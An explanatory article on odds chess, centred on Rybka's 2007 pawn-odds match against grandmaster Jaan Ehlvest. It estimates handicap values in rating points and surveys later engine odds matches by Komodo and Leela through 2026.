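# Rybka's 2007 pawn-odds match against grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, and what odds chess shows about superhuman skill

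## Chess odds, ratings and engines before 2007

Odds chess is chess with an agreed handicap, usually that the stronger side starts with less material. In March 2007 Rybka, then the leading chess engine (a program that chooses moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches), beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest 5½–2½ despite starting each of the eight games one pawn short. Engines have since given grandmasters odds of a knight and more. People who argue about AI systems more capable than humans cite such matches as evidence of how large a disadvantage superior skill can overcome. The strength of that evidence depends on how much a missing pawn worsens a player's results, which varies with who is playing.

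Odds-giving was at its peak in the 18th and early 19th centuries, when chess was largely a gambling game. The first major international tournament took place only in 1851. Before that, a master who wanted to earn money from chess mostly had to find amateurs willing to bet against him, and odds gave them a reason to play. François-André Philidor, the strongest player of the 18th century, gave odds in the great majority of his games. Paul Morphy, the American who outclassed everyone in the late 1850s, gave them in about 15 percent of his surviving games. Gersenson suggests in *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* that Morphy's greatest triumph may have been his decisive win in a match giving knight odds to James Thompson, one of the leading American players of the day. The English master Howard Staunton devoted just over 300 of the 510 pages in his 1849 handbook to games at odds.

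The odds also served as a rating system. Clubs spoke of a "rook player" or a "pawn and move player", meaning someone who needed that much help to hold his own against a master. The American grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman (2008), in *Rybka vs Meyer*, lists six handicaps in serious use in the mid-1800s:

- exchange odds: the stronger side gives up a rook and the weaker side a knight
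- pawn and move: the stronger side plays Black, so moves second, and starts without its f7 pawn
- pawn and two moves: the same, but White makes two moves before Black replies
- pawn and three moves
- knight odds
- rook odds

At odds of pawn and three moves, White had to keep his free moves within his own half of the board, because otherwise he could bring out his bishop and queen and force checkmate almost immediately.

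The practice faded for several reasons. The chess clock offered a simpler handicap, less thinking time. The Soviet Union paid its masters to be cultural figures and did not want hustlers. Players also came to study chess as a matter of best play on both sides, and a game that starts from a lost position adds little to that study. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, complained that odds taught the weaker player to trade pieces just to thin out the board. Kaufman adds that the general standard of play rose until nobody could reasonably give a piece to a strong player. A few champions still gave odds. Bobby Fischer gave a pawn and several moves to a master in New York, and in 2001 Garry Kasparov played four games against Terence Chapman, a London businessman of about master strength, giving him two pawns in each. Kasparov won two, lost one and drew one.

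### What a handicap costs

Engines score a position in pawns. In 2024 Kaufman published engine evaluations of the starting positions for the usual odds. Each figure below is the advantage of the side that receives the odds. A square's name combines its file (a to h, from White's left) and its rank (1 to 8, from White's side).

| Odds | What the stronger side concedes | Advantage in pawns |
|---|---|---|
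| The move | Only the right to move first | 0.17 |
| Pawn | The f2 pawn, playing White | 0.71 |
| Pawn and move | The f7 pawn, playing Black | 1.20 |
| Pawn and two moves | The f7 pawn, and White starts with two moves | 1.59 |
| Knight | A knight, playing White | 2.81 |
| Rook | The a1 rook, playing White | 3.70 |
| Queen | The queen, playing White | 7.95 |

These numbers do not match the scale that beginners learn, on which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Kaufman explains in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that the familiar scale holds for the endgame and is irrelevant to the initial position. He values a knight at about 3 f-pawns, a rook at about 4 and a queen at about 8. The rook drops most because it starts in a corner behind its own pawns and needs open files before it can do much. Kaufman found in a 1999 study of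 master games that every exchange of pawns helps it. The step from knight odds to rook odds is therefore a little under one pawn, compared with two on the beginner's scale.

The size of a pawn handicap depends a good deal on which pawn is missing. Without the a-pawn, the stronger side's rook has an open line from the first move. Without a centre pawn, a bishop or the queen can come out without a preparatory move. Removing the f-pawn gives the stronger side the least compensation and takes away one of the pawns that shelter the king, so the old masters who gave a single pawn always gave that one.

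Pawn and move is a larger handicap than the f2 pawn by 0.49, and the right to move first explains about two thirds of the difference. Moving first is worth 0.17, which a player who gives f2 keeps and a player who gives f7 concedes to the opponent, making a difference of 0.34. The rest comes from the black king's exposure without the f7 pawn. When White advances the king's pawn two squares (1.e4), the queen can go to h5 and check the king through the empty f7 square. Black's most natural reply, 1...e5, loses at once because the queen checks, Black blocks with the g-pawn, and the queen captures on e5, giving a second check and attacking the rook in the corner. Two more standard replies, 1...c5 and 1...d5, lose another pawn after the same check. Kaufman (2008), in *The Dzindzi*, judged giving up the f7 pawn a much larger handicap than giving up any other black pawn, except perhaps the g-pawn,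 because Black can hardly develop and castle without making further concessions. The version of Rybka current in 2008 scored the position after 1.e4 at +1.17, close to the later figure in the table, and the position after the quieter 1.d4 at +0.91.

None of this settles whether the player receiving odds should win with perfect play. According to The Chess Variant Pages' *Pawn and Move*, pawn-and-move odds give White a big edge but perhaps not a forced win. But a strong player who is a knight up can win just by trading pieces, as Kaufman noted, so a player who gives knight odds is counting on the opponent to make mistakes.

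### Handicaps in rating points

The modern measure of playing strength is the Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the expected score is

expected score = 1/(1+10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. The higher-rated player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. A handicap then has an Elo value too, namely the rating gap that it cancels, so that the two players score evenly.

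Kaufman tried to measure such values in 1999. From a database of about 925,000 games, he kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players were rated at least 2300, roughly master strength. He searched these for a given material imbalance that lasted at least three full moves, then compared the players' results with what their ratings predicted. He estimated that a single pawn was worth about 200 rating points, in a passage reproduced in Chess for All Ages' *A Pawn Equals 200 Rating Points* (2013). The figure is uncertain because players often give up a pawn on purpose, for active pieces or an attack, and Kaufman had to assume how much this compensation was worth on average. He settled on half a pawn, which he called "fair but arbitrary".

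He also reached the same number another way. White's results in master play correspond to an advantage of about 40 rating points. Moving first puts White half a turn ahead, so a full turn is worth about 80 points. According to opening theory, a pawn is worth between two and three turns at the start of the game, and two and a half turns are worth 200 points. The agreement is reassuring, though the range of two to three turns corresponds to anything from 160 to 240 points.

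Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, explains in lecture notes why material and rating can be converted into each other. Expected score plotted against an engine's evaluation forms a logistic curve, the same kind of S-shaped curve that the Elo formula produces from rating differences. A deficit on one scale can therefore offset a surplus on the other. Regan adds that differences in how engines value a pawn complicate the conversion. Stockfish, for years one of the strongest engines, was notorious for high evaluations in positions with only a moderate advantage. Another complication is that the steepness of the curve depends on how strong the players are.

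The Elo value of knight odds depends heavily on the players' strength. In 2008 Kaufman estimated that a knight was worth around 1,000 Elo points when the player receiving it was near the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. Kaufman, rated about 2400, had played many knight-odds games against students and broke even with those rated around 1800, which makes the knight worth 600 points. He thought an 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400 player, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900. Between average eight-year-olds it might be worth 50 points. Weaker players are more likely to blunder away a piece or more anyway, so starting without a knight has less effect on the result.

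Kaufman's later estimates follow the same pattern, with smaller numbers. In his 2024 tables for games with ten minutes a side plus ten seconds a move, knight odds are fair when a 1600 player faces someone rated about 260 points lower, a 2000 player someone about 360 points lower, and Magnus Carlsen, whose rating he rounded to 2900, someone about 700 points lower. The value of pawn and move varies similarly. A 19th-century authority cited by The Chess Variant Pages equated it with winning twice as often as losing, or about 125 rating points today, while Kaufman put it at 400 points for Carlsen. In the computer-chess forum thread *question to Prof Hyatt regarding milov vs rybka*, the programmer Robert Hyatt, posting as bob, guessed that a pawn means very little between players rated 1000 and is "almost winning" between the best grandmasters.

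A grandmaster who accepts a pawn from an engine is thus near the top of the rating scale, where a pawn counts most and the estimates are least certain. Kaufman's estimate of 200 points applies to games between human masters. Using it for an engine rated hundreds of points above any human extrapolates beyond the data, and Hyatt doubted that the Elo scale was linear in that range. Kaufman also reckons that, for the same two players, a fair handicap is about twice as large in three-minute games as in slow ones.

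### Engines against grandmasters, and Rybka

While humans could still beat the best machines, matches between them were competitive without odds. Kasparov, as world champion, beat IBM's Deep Thought in both their games in 1989 and its successor Deep Blue over six games in 1996. Deep Blue won the return match in 1997 by 3½–2½, and people disputed for years whether the conditions had favoured the machine. IBM then retired Deep Blue, which was a specialised computer. In 2002 and 2003 Kasparov and his successor Vladimir Kramnik played a total of three matches against commercial programs and drew all three.

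Engines overtook the top players soon after. In June 2005 Hydra, a program running on purpose-built hardware, scored 5½ out of 6 against Michael Adams, the English grandmaster then ranked seventh in the world. In late 2006 Deep Fritz, a program anyone could buy, beat Kramnik 4–2 without losing a game. Kramnik overlooked a threat of checkmate on the next move in one game. That was the last major match between a leading player and an engine on even terms. People would have learned nothing new from another, so engine developers who wanted a real contest with a grandmaster had to give odds.

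Rybka was by then stronger than Fritz. Its author, Vasik Rajlich, is an international master who started working on the program in early 2003. In January 2004 Rybka finished 53rd out of 54 in an online tournament. In December 2005 Rajlich released the first public version, and Rybka won the international computer championship in Paderborn, Germany, ahead of several established engines. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association stripped Rybka of its world computer championship titles for plagiarizing the engines Crafty and Fruit, a ruling that remains disputed.

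Kaufman joined Rajlich's team at the start of 2007 and took charge of the evaluation function, the part of the program that scores positions, which incorporated his work on the value of material. He was a 59-year-old international master and would become a grandmaster the following year by winning the world senior championship. He had played odds games since childhood. In *Chess Board Options*, Kaufman (2021) recalls that players in his father's circle gave him odds of a rook or a knight when he was about ten, and that he gave his father odds of a rook and a knight in his father's old age. He described his target for Rybka as successfully giving pawn and move to a grandmaster in a serious match. He planned to get there in steps, starting with Rybka playing White with one pawn missing.

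## The two matches between Rybka and Ehlvest in 2007

Kaufman's first opponent for Rybka was Jaan Ehlvest, then aged 44. Ehlvest came from Tallinn, became a grandmaster in 1987, when Estonia was still part of the Soviet Union, and was ranked fifth in the world in January 1991. He had represented the United States since 2006. His rating was 2610, only 50 points below his peak, but he was no longer among the world's leading players. Dave McClain called him "past his prime" during the match, in the computer-chess forum thread *so what is a fair GM handicap vs Rybka?* Ehlvest was still far stronger than most of the people who had taken odds from Philidor or Morphy.

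### The March match

Ehlvest and Rybka played eight games from 6 to 8 March 2007. Rybka had White in every game and started each one missing a different pawn. Each player had 45 minutes for the whole game plus ten seconds per move. Rybka ran on a computer with four processor cores. It won four games, drew three and lost one.

The Rybka team used an "anti-human" version of the engine that was not on sale and an opening book for the handicap positions, according to its match page, which the chess.com blogger batgirl quotes in *Smoke and Mirrors*. The team kept both secret. A normal opening book is useless when a pawn is missing, because no position matches the stored ones. The special book gave Rybka prepared replies in positions that Ehlvest had hardly ever seen. Ehlvest also seems to have prepared little. In a statement that Chess Daily News republished before Rybka's next odds match, the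 team noted that he "plays tournaments virtually non-stop" and expected the next grandmaster to prepare much more.

The handicap was well short of pawn and move, Kaufman's eventual target. Rybka moved first in every game. It played only one of the eight games without the f2 pawn, a serious loss, and even that handicap is about half a pawn smaller than pawn and move. Most of the other missing pawns weakened Rybka less. The team evidently took this seriously. When it announced that Rybka would alternate colours in the next match, it said the change removed the objection that Rybka had not been giving "a full 'pawn handicap'".

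The time limit also favoured Rybka. In a 60-move game, 45 minutes plus 10 seconds a move gives each side 55 minutes, compared with two hours under the usual limit for serious games at the time, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Fast games suit engines because a human in a hurry overlooks things. One poster in the forum thread *GM Dzindzichashvili* argued that an extra pawn "does not really matter" to a player who is going to lose material in time trouble anyway.

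Kaufman's own estimates show how much speed could matter. On 8 March, the last day of the match, he posted his estimate of the rating a player would need for an even game with Rybka at knight odds, and Uri Blass relayed it in the thread on fair handicaps. Kaufman thought it would take 2400 in games of five minutes a side, but only 2000 with two hours for 40 moves. By that estimate, the slower game was worth 400 rating points to the human. The effect need not be so large for a grandmaster a pawn up, and 45 minutes is much longer than five. Fifteen years later, in the forum thread *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match* (2022), Kaufman suggested that one 2007 version of Rybka, running on a single processor thread, might perform at 2825 against grandmasters in classical chess and at about 2961, or 136 points higher, in games of 15'+10".

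### What eight games can establish

Rybka scored 5½ points from 8, or 0.6875 per game. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating gap that corresponds to a score s:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(s/(1−s))

For s = 0.6875 the fraction is 2.2, so Rybka, a pawn down, played like someone rated 137 points above Ehlvest. This gap is almost exactly the difference Kaufman later suggested between rapid and classical play. The March games were slower than his rapid example, so only part of that difference would apply, but a match at classical speed could have been much closer.

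Eight games also leave a wide margin of error. The individual results (four ones, three halves and a zero) have a standard deviation of about 0.35. Dividing by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of about 0.12 for the average score. A rough 95% range extends two standard errors either way, from 0.45 to 0.93. In rating terms, that is anywhere from 40 points below Ehlvest to 450 above him, which includes an even match. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the calculation treats the games as eight trials of the same thing when each began from a different position.

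Another check is to leave out the draws and count only the five decisive games, of which Rybka won four. If each side had an equal chance of winning each of these games, Rybka would win at least four in 6 of the 32 possible outcomes, or about 19% of the time, which is normally too high a probability to rule out luck.

The match gives better evidence on whether Rybka was stronger than Ehlvest at all. If a pawn is worth 200 rating points, as Kaufman estimates, and having Black takes away about 35, Ehlvest should have scored nearly 6 out of 8 against a human of his own strength. That figure may be somewhat too high, because some of the handicaps were mild, but he scored only 2½. The result is therefore strong evidence that Rybka's superiority cancelled most or all of the handicap, but only weak evidence that Rybka was still the favourite.

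Opinion among computer-chess enthusiasts was similar. The thread on fair handicaps included a poll on what odds would make a match between Rybka and a grandmaster even. Of 28 voters, 14 chose pawn and move, the smallest handicap on the list. Nine chose two pawns, with or without the move, and five chose a knight or more.

Tord Romstad, a chess programmer who later helped create Stockfish, thought such matches were worth playing because they could teach people about chess. Some posters wanted to cut the engine's thinking time instead. Romstad replied that programmers already knew roughly what effect that would have, since doubling a computer's speed added about 60 Elo points in games between engines. Nobody knew how many Elo points a pawn or a knight was worth, or how much extra material a top grandmaster would need to beat a perfect player.

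The March result does allow an estimate, using Kaufman's method for turning a match score into a rating. He starts from the human's rating, adds the gap that corresponds to the score, and corrects by 35 points for the advantage of having White. For March this gives 2610 + 137 − 35, or 2712, as Rybka's performance while a pawn down. The pawn's cost is the difference between 2712 and Rybka's full strength, and the full strength is hard to pin down:

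- On the CCRL list, which ranks engines by their games against each other, Rybka 2.2 on four processors had 3105 points in June 2007, according to a reader's comment under Chess Daily News' *Deep Fritz*. That would make the cost about 390 points. But no games against humans tie the CCRL scale to human ratings.
- Kaufman put the version on sale at the end of 2007 at about 2950 on the human scale, judging by a later match against a grandmaster. That would make the cost about 240 points.

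Sampling error adds to the problem. Rybka and Ehlvest would have had to play about 120 games to fix Rybka's margin to within 50 points either way. Another poster in the thread, mschribr, told Romstad that anyone who wanted to know the value of a pawn should have two copies of Rybka play 100 games, with one copy a pawn short. That would give a precise figure for games between engines, but it would not show what a grandmaster should expect.

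### The objection about unfamiliar positions

Some people thought the handicap had put Ehlvest at a disadvantage, because he was used to normal chess and each game started him in a wholly unfamiliar position. Andy Soltis (2007) reported this argument in *Computer at Odds with Booked-Up Foe*, his chess column for the New York Post, and called it an excuse. The Dutch grandmaster Hans Ree titled his sceptical article on the match "The Advantage of Giving Odds".

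The sensible idea behind the paradox is that much of a grandmaster's knowledge becomes unreliable when a pawn is missing from the start. Grandmasters rely heavily on remembering which squares the pieces belong on in a given opening, which plans have worked, and which exchanges lead to a good endgame. An engine calculates in a strange position just as it does in a familiar one. Thomas Mayer wrote in another forum thread, *Rybka vs top human match*, that a human might have more trouble in unusual situations than a computer that still computes "with his full power". On this view, the pawn Ehlvest received was worth less to him than its evaluation suggested, because he could no longer use some of his knowledge.

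Batgirl thought that Ree had not gone far enough, and her complaint applied to human-computer matches in general. An engine with an opening book plays the opening from stored moves, so only the human can go wrong there. She valued this advantage at pawn and move. Known endgame techniques were worth still more to the machine, and human tiredness, worry and distraction might raise the total to a knight. She wanted engines to play without opening books and endgame databases.

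Her first point applies only partly to the March games. Rybka could not use the accumulated theory of normal chess in them either, and had to rely on what its team had prepared for the handicap positions. But only Rybka's side had such preparation, which strengthens the objection about unfamiliar positions.

### Kaufman's offer and the July rematch

After the March match Kaufman made a public offer, which Chess Daily News reprinted. Some people believed that a grandmaster could still compete with Rybka without material odds if Rybka lost its other advantages. Kaufman promised $1,000 of his own money to any grandmaster who could win a six-game match on those terms, and $500 for a drawn match. The grandmaster would have White in every game and 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Rybka would have 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. Rybka's opening book would stop after three moves, and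 it would have no endgame tablebases, which are files of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. Its hash table, which stores the results of positions it has already searched, would be limited to 512 megabytes. They would play two games a day for three days at Kaufman's home in Potomac, Maryland, and the grandmaster could ask for two five-minute breaks in each game.

Many readers expected the human to do well. One commenter under the offer considered a middling grandmaster a 2–1 favourite and a top grandmaster an overwhelming favourite. In the thread *Rybka vs top human match*, the poster M Ansari reported Rajlich's estimate that playing without its opening book would weaken Rybka by 50 to 80 Elo points. Ansari thought a well-prepared grandmaster could raise that loss to 200 or 300 points by steering the game into sharp openings, where Rybka would have to find in minutes what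 human analysts had worked out over many years. He gave a grandmaster rated 2650 or more an even chance of winning the match.

Ehlvest accepted, and he and Rybka played in July. Rybka won 4½–1½ without losing a game.

| | March | July |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 8 | 6 |
| Material | Rybka a pawn short | Equal |
| Ehlvest's colour | Black | White |
| Ehlvest's time | 45'+10" | 90'+30" |
| Rybka's time | 45'+10" | 45'+15" |
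| Rybka's opening book | Special book for the handicap | First three moves only |
| Rybka's wins, draws and losses | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Ehlvest's share of the points | 31% | 25% |

In the game that Soltis printed, Rybka had no stored opening moves to follow after its third move, which left it with less opening knowledge than some beginners have. Soltis wrote that it "simply outplayed Ehlvest again in middlegames". A reader who had watched nearly all the games live was more impressed by Ehlvest, commenting that Ehlvest had reached a winning position at least once but could not keep up such a high level for a whole game.

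The rematch counts against the view that strange positions were the main cause of Ehlvest's defeat in March. In July he played normal chess with the white pieces and twice as much time as Rybka, but scored a smaller share of the points. The rematch also tested batgirl's proposal fairly directly, since Rybka had no endgame tablebases and almost no opening book. It only partly tested the effect of the speed of play, because Ehlvest had a full classical time allowance but Rybka was not missing a pawn, and neither match combined the two conditions.

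The sample was again small. If the handicap had made the players equal, Rybka would still have had a one-in-eight chance of winning all three decisive games. Over both matches, Rybka won seven of the eight decisive games, and its chance of winning at least seven against an equal opponent is about 3.5%. This is reasonable evidence that the two sets of handicaps together were not enough to make Ehlvest Rybka's equal.

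Not all of the July terms disadvantaged Rybka. Kaufman was to choose the three-move openings himself, which he said was for variety and to avoid "prepared games". Mayer expected him to pick little-studied but sound sidelines. Such a short book takes away Rybka's stored knowledge, but it also makes it harder for the grandmaster to use his own, which was the basis of Ansari's forecast.

The larger difficulty is that when Ehlvest no longer had the extra pawn, he also returned to normal positions. Kaufman's method puts Rybka's July performance at 2610 + 191 + 35, or 2836. Adding Rajlich's 50 to 80 points for the missing opening book gives about 2900, a little under 200 points above the March figure. That is close to Kaufman's old value for a pawn, but the two matches had only 14 games in total, so the agreement may well be luck. The calculation also leaves out Ehlvest's extra time in July.

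More importantly, the figure measures what the pawn was worth to Ehlvest minus whatever he lost by playing unfamiliar positions. If an extra pawn is worth 300 points to a grandmaster who is used to having one, and the unfamiliar positions weakened Ehlvest by 100, the two scores would look the same. To separate the two amounts, Rybka would have to give the same odds to a grandmaster who had practised with them. The team expected a closer approximation to that test from its next opponent, Joel Benjamin, who had helped to prepare Deep Blue and was likely to study for the match.

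## Odds matches against grandmasters from August 2007 to 2026

Between August 2007 and 2026, the handicap an engine could give a grandmaster and still win grew from a pawn to a knight, and sometimes to a queen in games of three minutes a side. The time limits mostly became shorter as the handicaps grew, so the handicaps can't be compared without them. The table lists the main matches of Rybka and the engines that later took over its role, Komodo and Leela Chess Zero, with the engine's points first in each score.

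| Date | Engine | Opponent (rating) | Odds | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Rybka | Joel Benjamin (about 2560) | A different pawn each game, alternating colours | 60'+30" | 4½–3½ |
| March 2008 | Rybka | Roman Dzindzichashvili (2548) | A different pawn each game, Rybka always Black | 45'+10" | 4–4 |
| June 2008 | Rybka | John Meyer (2284) | Knight | – | 0–4 |
| July 2008 | Rybka | Dzindzichashvili (2548) | Pawn and move | 30'+20" | 2½–1½ |
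| September 2008 | Rybka | Vadim Milov (2705) | None (2 games), pawn and move (2), exchange (4) | 90'+30" | 3½–4½ |
| August 2015 | Komodo | Petr Neuman (2464) | Two pawns (5), pawn and move (1) | 45'+15" | 2–4 |
| September 2015 | Komodo | Sergei Movsesian (2658) | Pawn and move (4), exchange (2) | 45'+15" | 4½–1½ |
| 2016 | Komodo | Hikaru Nakamura | Four different handicaps | – | 2½–1½ |
| 2018 | Komodo | Maxime Vachier-Lagrave | Six different handicaps | 15'+2" | 4½–1½ |
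| Spring 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon | Knight | 15'+10" | 1–5 |
| November 2020 | Komodo | Nakamura | Two pawns | 15' | 6½–1½ |
| March 2024 | Leela | David Navara (2688) | Knight | 5'+3" to 3'+1" | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Leela | Awonder Liang (2687) | Knight | From 10'+5" to 3'+2" | 9½–4½ |
| November 2025 | Leela | 19 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90'+30" | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Leela | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 in blitz) | Queen for a knight | 3'+1" | 14–20 |

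### Rybka reaches pawn and move

The Benjamin match dealt with several complaints about Rybka's win over Ehlvest in March 2007. Benjamin chose a longer time limit, and Rybka had Black in four of the eight games. According to the terms published by Chess Daily News, Rybka was missing a rook's pawn or a bishop's pawn in those four games. A missing rook's pawn is a small handicap, but playing Black as well gave Benjamin a substantial advantage. In the game without the f7 pawn, Rybka gave full pawn-and-move odds.

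Benjamin had beaten Deep Blue 2–0 in 1995, and he was confident that he would not lose. Rybka won 4½–3½, despite a game that its team had to forfeit after setting an invalid option. Counting the replay of that game instead would have made the score 5–3. Calculated from the official score by the method used for the March match, Rybka's performance was about 2600 while a pawn down, about 110 points lower than in March. The slower games, the black pieces, a better-prepared opponent or chance could each explain the drop.

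Dzindzichashvili had once been among the world's ten best players. Rybka took Black in all eight games against him, and each side won two. For the tiebreak, Kaufman used a computer with eight processor cores instead of four, and he raised the handicap to pawn and move. Dzindzichashvili fell ill during the first attempt at the tiebreak and lost three games, which Kaufman thought unfair to count. They played again on 28 July 2008, and Rybka won one game and drew three.

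For this match Kaufman used Rybka's contempt setting. An engine normally scores a draw as 0.00, so an engine that is 0.9 pawns behind will repeat moves to draw if it can. Kaufman set contempt to 60, which made a draw count as −0.6 pawns. Rybka would still take a draw when it was further behind than that, but would play on once Dzindzichashvili had lost most of his initial advantage. Kaufman later recommended a contempt of about two thirds of the evaluation at the start of the game.

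The result barely met the target Kaufman had set when he joined the team. In the third game, Dzindzichashvili's advantage rose to two pawns, and he missed a clear win. He later offered a draw because he was short of time and could not see how to make progress. When Kaufman had Rybka play out the final position at three seconds a move, White won. Kaufman accepted that the match might have gone differently at a standard tournament time limit.

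Knight odds were still far too large for Rybka to overcome. John Meyer, a FIDE Master (the title below international master), won all four of his games at those odds. He lost a rematch at pawn and three moves 3–1. His brother Eugene, an international master rated 2443, lost 3½–½ at pawn and two moves in August 2008.

Milov gave Rybka its hardest test. He was ranked 28th in the world and had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The match mixed three kinds of game, and Rybka's score fell as soon as it gave material:

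- In two normal games with Black, Rybka scored 1½.
- In two games at pawn and move, it scored ½.
- In four games at exchange odds, it scored 1½, with three draws and a loss.

Kaufman (2008), in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, wrote that Milov played very well and avoided complicated tactics. In the pawn-and-move game that Rybka lost, the position became blocked early, and Milov slowly built an attack on the king while Rybka made waiting moves until it was too late for counterplay. Kaufman faulted Rybka for often closing the position when it was behind in material. It did so because a closed position made a draw more likely, but such positions suit a patient human. Kaufman also thought he should have set contempt higher than the 50 he used.

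He concluded that pawn and move had been too generous against an elite grandmaster at that speed. Even so, the match does not suggest that Rybka played badly. From games between engines, he valued pawn and move at about 500 rating points for a 2700 player, exchange odds at 450 and the white pieces at 50. The odds averaged 363 points over the eight games, which puts Rybka's performance at about 3025. As with the pawn in March, values from engine games may not hold for a grandmaster.

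### Komodo: two pawns, but not a knight

Kaufman later co-developed Komodo, which was the top-rated engine by 2015. Its first opponent that year was Neuman, whom Gersenson, the organiser, lists as a grandmaster. Komodo played five games without its c2 and f2 pawns. It drew the first two, one of them with a piece sacrifice. Neuman then won three endgames in a row by setting up a solid pawn structure and exchanging pieces. In the last game he took pawn and move instead, and lost in 34 moves.

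Movsesian, a former top-ten player, did not win a game against Komodo, which scored 3–1 at pawn and move and 1½–½ at exchange odds. In the exchange games, Movsesian's queenside rook started on b8, so he could not castle on that side. Kaufman had asked for a rule like this after the Milov match, in which Milov could castle on either side and Rybka on only one. Movsesian was rated less than 50 points below Milov, so Komodo's result was a clear improvement on Rybka's against Milov, although the games were about half as long.

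The matches with Nakamura in 2016 and Vachier-Lagrave in 2018 give weaker evidence about any particular handicap, because the odds changed every game. Nakamura drew at pawn and move, pawn odds and exchange odds, then lost when he received four free moves. Vachier-Lagrave won one of his six games and drew one.

*Stockfish Handicap Matches* (Kaufman, 2020) reports that by July 2020 Komodo had an overwhelming score at 45'+15" against grandmasters, including some rated around 2600, when it played White without two pawns. Strong grandmasters gave it much more trouble when it played Black without two pawns. Nakamura won none of his eight games at two-pawn odds that November.

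The Australian grandmaster Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 at knight odds, losing the first game to a blunder and then winning five in a row. Most commentators had expected Komodo to win this match as well. Three more grandmasters beat Komodo's successor, Komodo Dragon, with the same odds and time limit: Anthony Wirig by 6–3 in 2021, and Eugene Perelshteyn and Ben Finegold by 4–2 each in January 2022. The humans scored 19 points from 27 games in these four matches, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 150 points. Both engines were much stronger than Rybka at normal chess, but they did not overcome the loss of a knight in these matches.

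### Why an ordinary engine plays odds games badly

Part of the trouble was how engines choose moves. An ordinary engine works backwards from the positions at the end of its search, assuming that the opponent will always make the best reply. It then plays the move with the highest resulting score.

That rule works well when the game is level. When the engine starts a knight down, every move loses against perfect replies, and the engine picks the one with the smallest deficit. Suppose one move allows a trade of queens and scores −2.7. Another keeps the queens on and scores −3.2, but only because of a single reply that is hard to find. A grandmaster might win 95 games out of 100 after the first move and 75 after the second. The engine will choose the first move, because its calculation assumes that the grandmaster will find the reply.

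A position from Leela's later match with Liang shows the same problem. One move gave up a rook, and another allowed a forced checkmate that began with a sacrifice. An ordinary engine would give up the rook, because it scores a forced checkmate as worse than any loss of material. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman (2024) preferred to allow the checkmate. He argued that being another rook down is like resigning, while even a grandmaster might miss the combination if he isn't told it is there.

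Contempt, as Rybka used it, helps only a little with this. It makes the engine turn down some draws, but does not help it judge which lost positions are harder for the opponent to win.

### Leela's versions for odds games

Leela Chess Zero scores positions with a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself. The network estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and guides the choice of moves to search. Kaufman recalls in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the odds project began when a Leela developer known as Naphthalin suggested that contempt would make Leela much better at giving odds.

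Leela's contempt does more than Rybka's. The user enters an assumed rating advantage over the opponent, and the program adjusts its win, draw and loss probabilities to match. This raises its evaluation of complicated positions more than simple ones, because a weaker opponent has more chances to go wrong in them. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives a setting of 450 for an early version of the knight-odds bot on the chess server Lichess.

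The grandmaster Matthew Sadler commentated on Leela's match with Navara on 30 March 2024. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, explains that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension. Leela often sacrificed one or two more pawns to do this. It sometimes exchanged pieces too, trading off an opponent's active piece and then using its pawns to hem in the rest. In the month before the match, playing without its b1 knight, it had a performance rating of 2818 on Lichess against opponents whose ratings averaged 2389.

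Navara still won 7–3, with six wins, two draws and two losses. He had played through more than 250 of the bot's games and worked out five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock. After winning the first two games at 5'+3", he chose to play faster. He scored 4½ from six games at 3'+2", but only half a point from two at 3'+1".

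This version still used a network trained for normal chess, which had little practice with the positions that arise in odds games. Such networks got worse quickly as more pieces were missing, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). The problem was worst without bishops, because Leela played as if they were still there and neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence left.

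The developers therefore took standard Leela networks and trained them further for odds games. By January 2025 a single specialised network covered both knight and rook odds. It searched 20,000 positions per move, which took almost no time. It also used an opening book, and Kaufman had chosen the openings partly by how well they worked against humans.

*Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the match with Liang on 12 December 2024 as the first official event for a specialised network. Liang was ranked 42nd in the world, and his rating was within a point of Navara's. He won one game, lost six and drew seven. The two matches are easiest to compare at 3'+2", where Navara had scored 75% over six games and Liang scored 20% over ten, a difference of about 430 rating points. The size of the change is uncertain because the samples are small and Navara had prepared unusually hard.

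But Liang's result depended on the time control. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that all six of Liang's losses came in the ten games at 3'+2". He won one of the other four games and drew three. Shortly before, an anonymous grandmaster from Israel had lost to the bot by only 5½–4½ at 20'+5", according to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*.

Other leading players did no better than Liang in fast games. The forum thread *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024) counts 38 blitz games at knight odds against Liang, Anish Giri and Jorden van Foreest, all ranked in the world's top 50. Leela won 27 and drew 11. A later post adds four games by an account that almost certainly belonged to Giri, who won one and lost three.

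### Rook and queen odds

The event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a more serious test because the games had a classical time limit. They were played at a chess club, which ruled out computer help, and the Leela Chess Zero project offered prize money for draws as well as wins. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321, about the level of a FIDE Master. The score and rating imply that its opponents averaged roughly 2165, so most were well below grandmaster strength.

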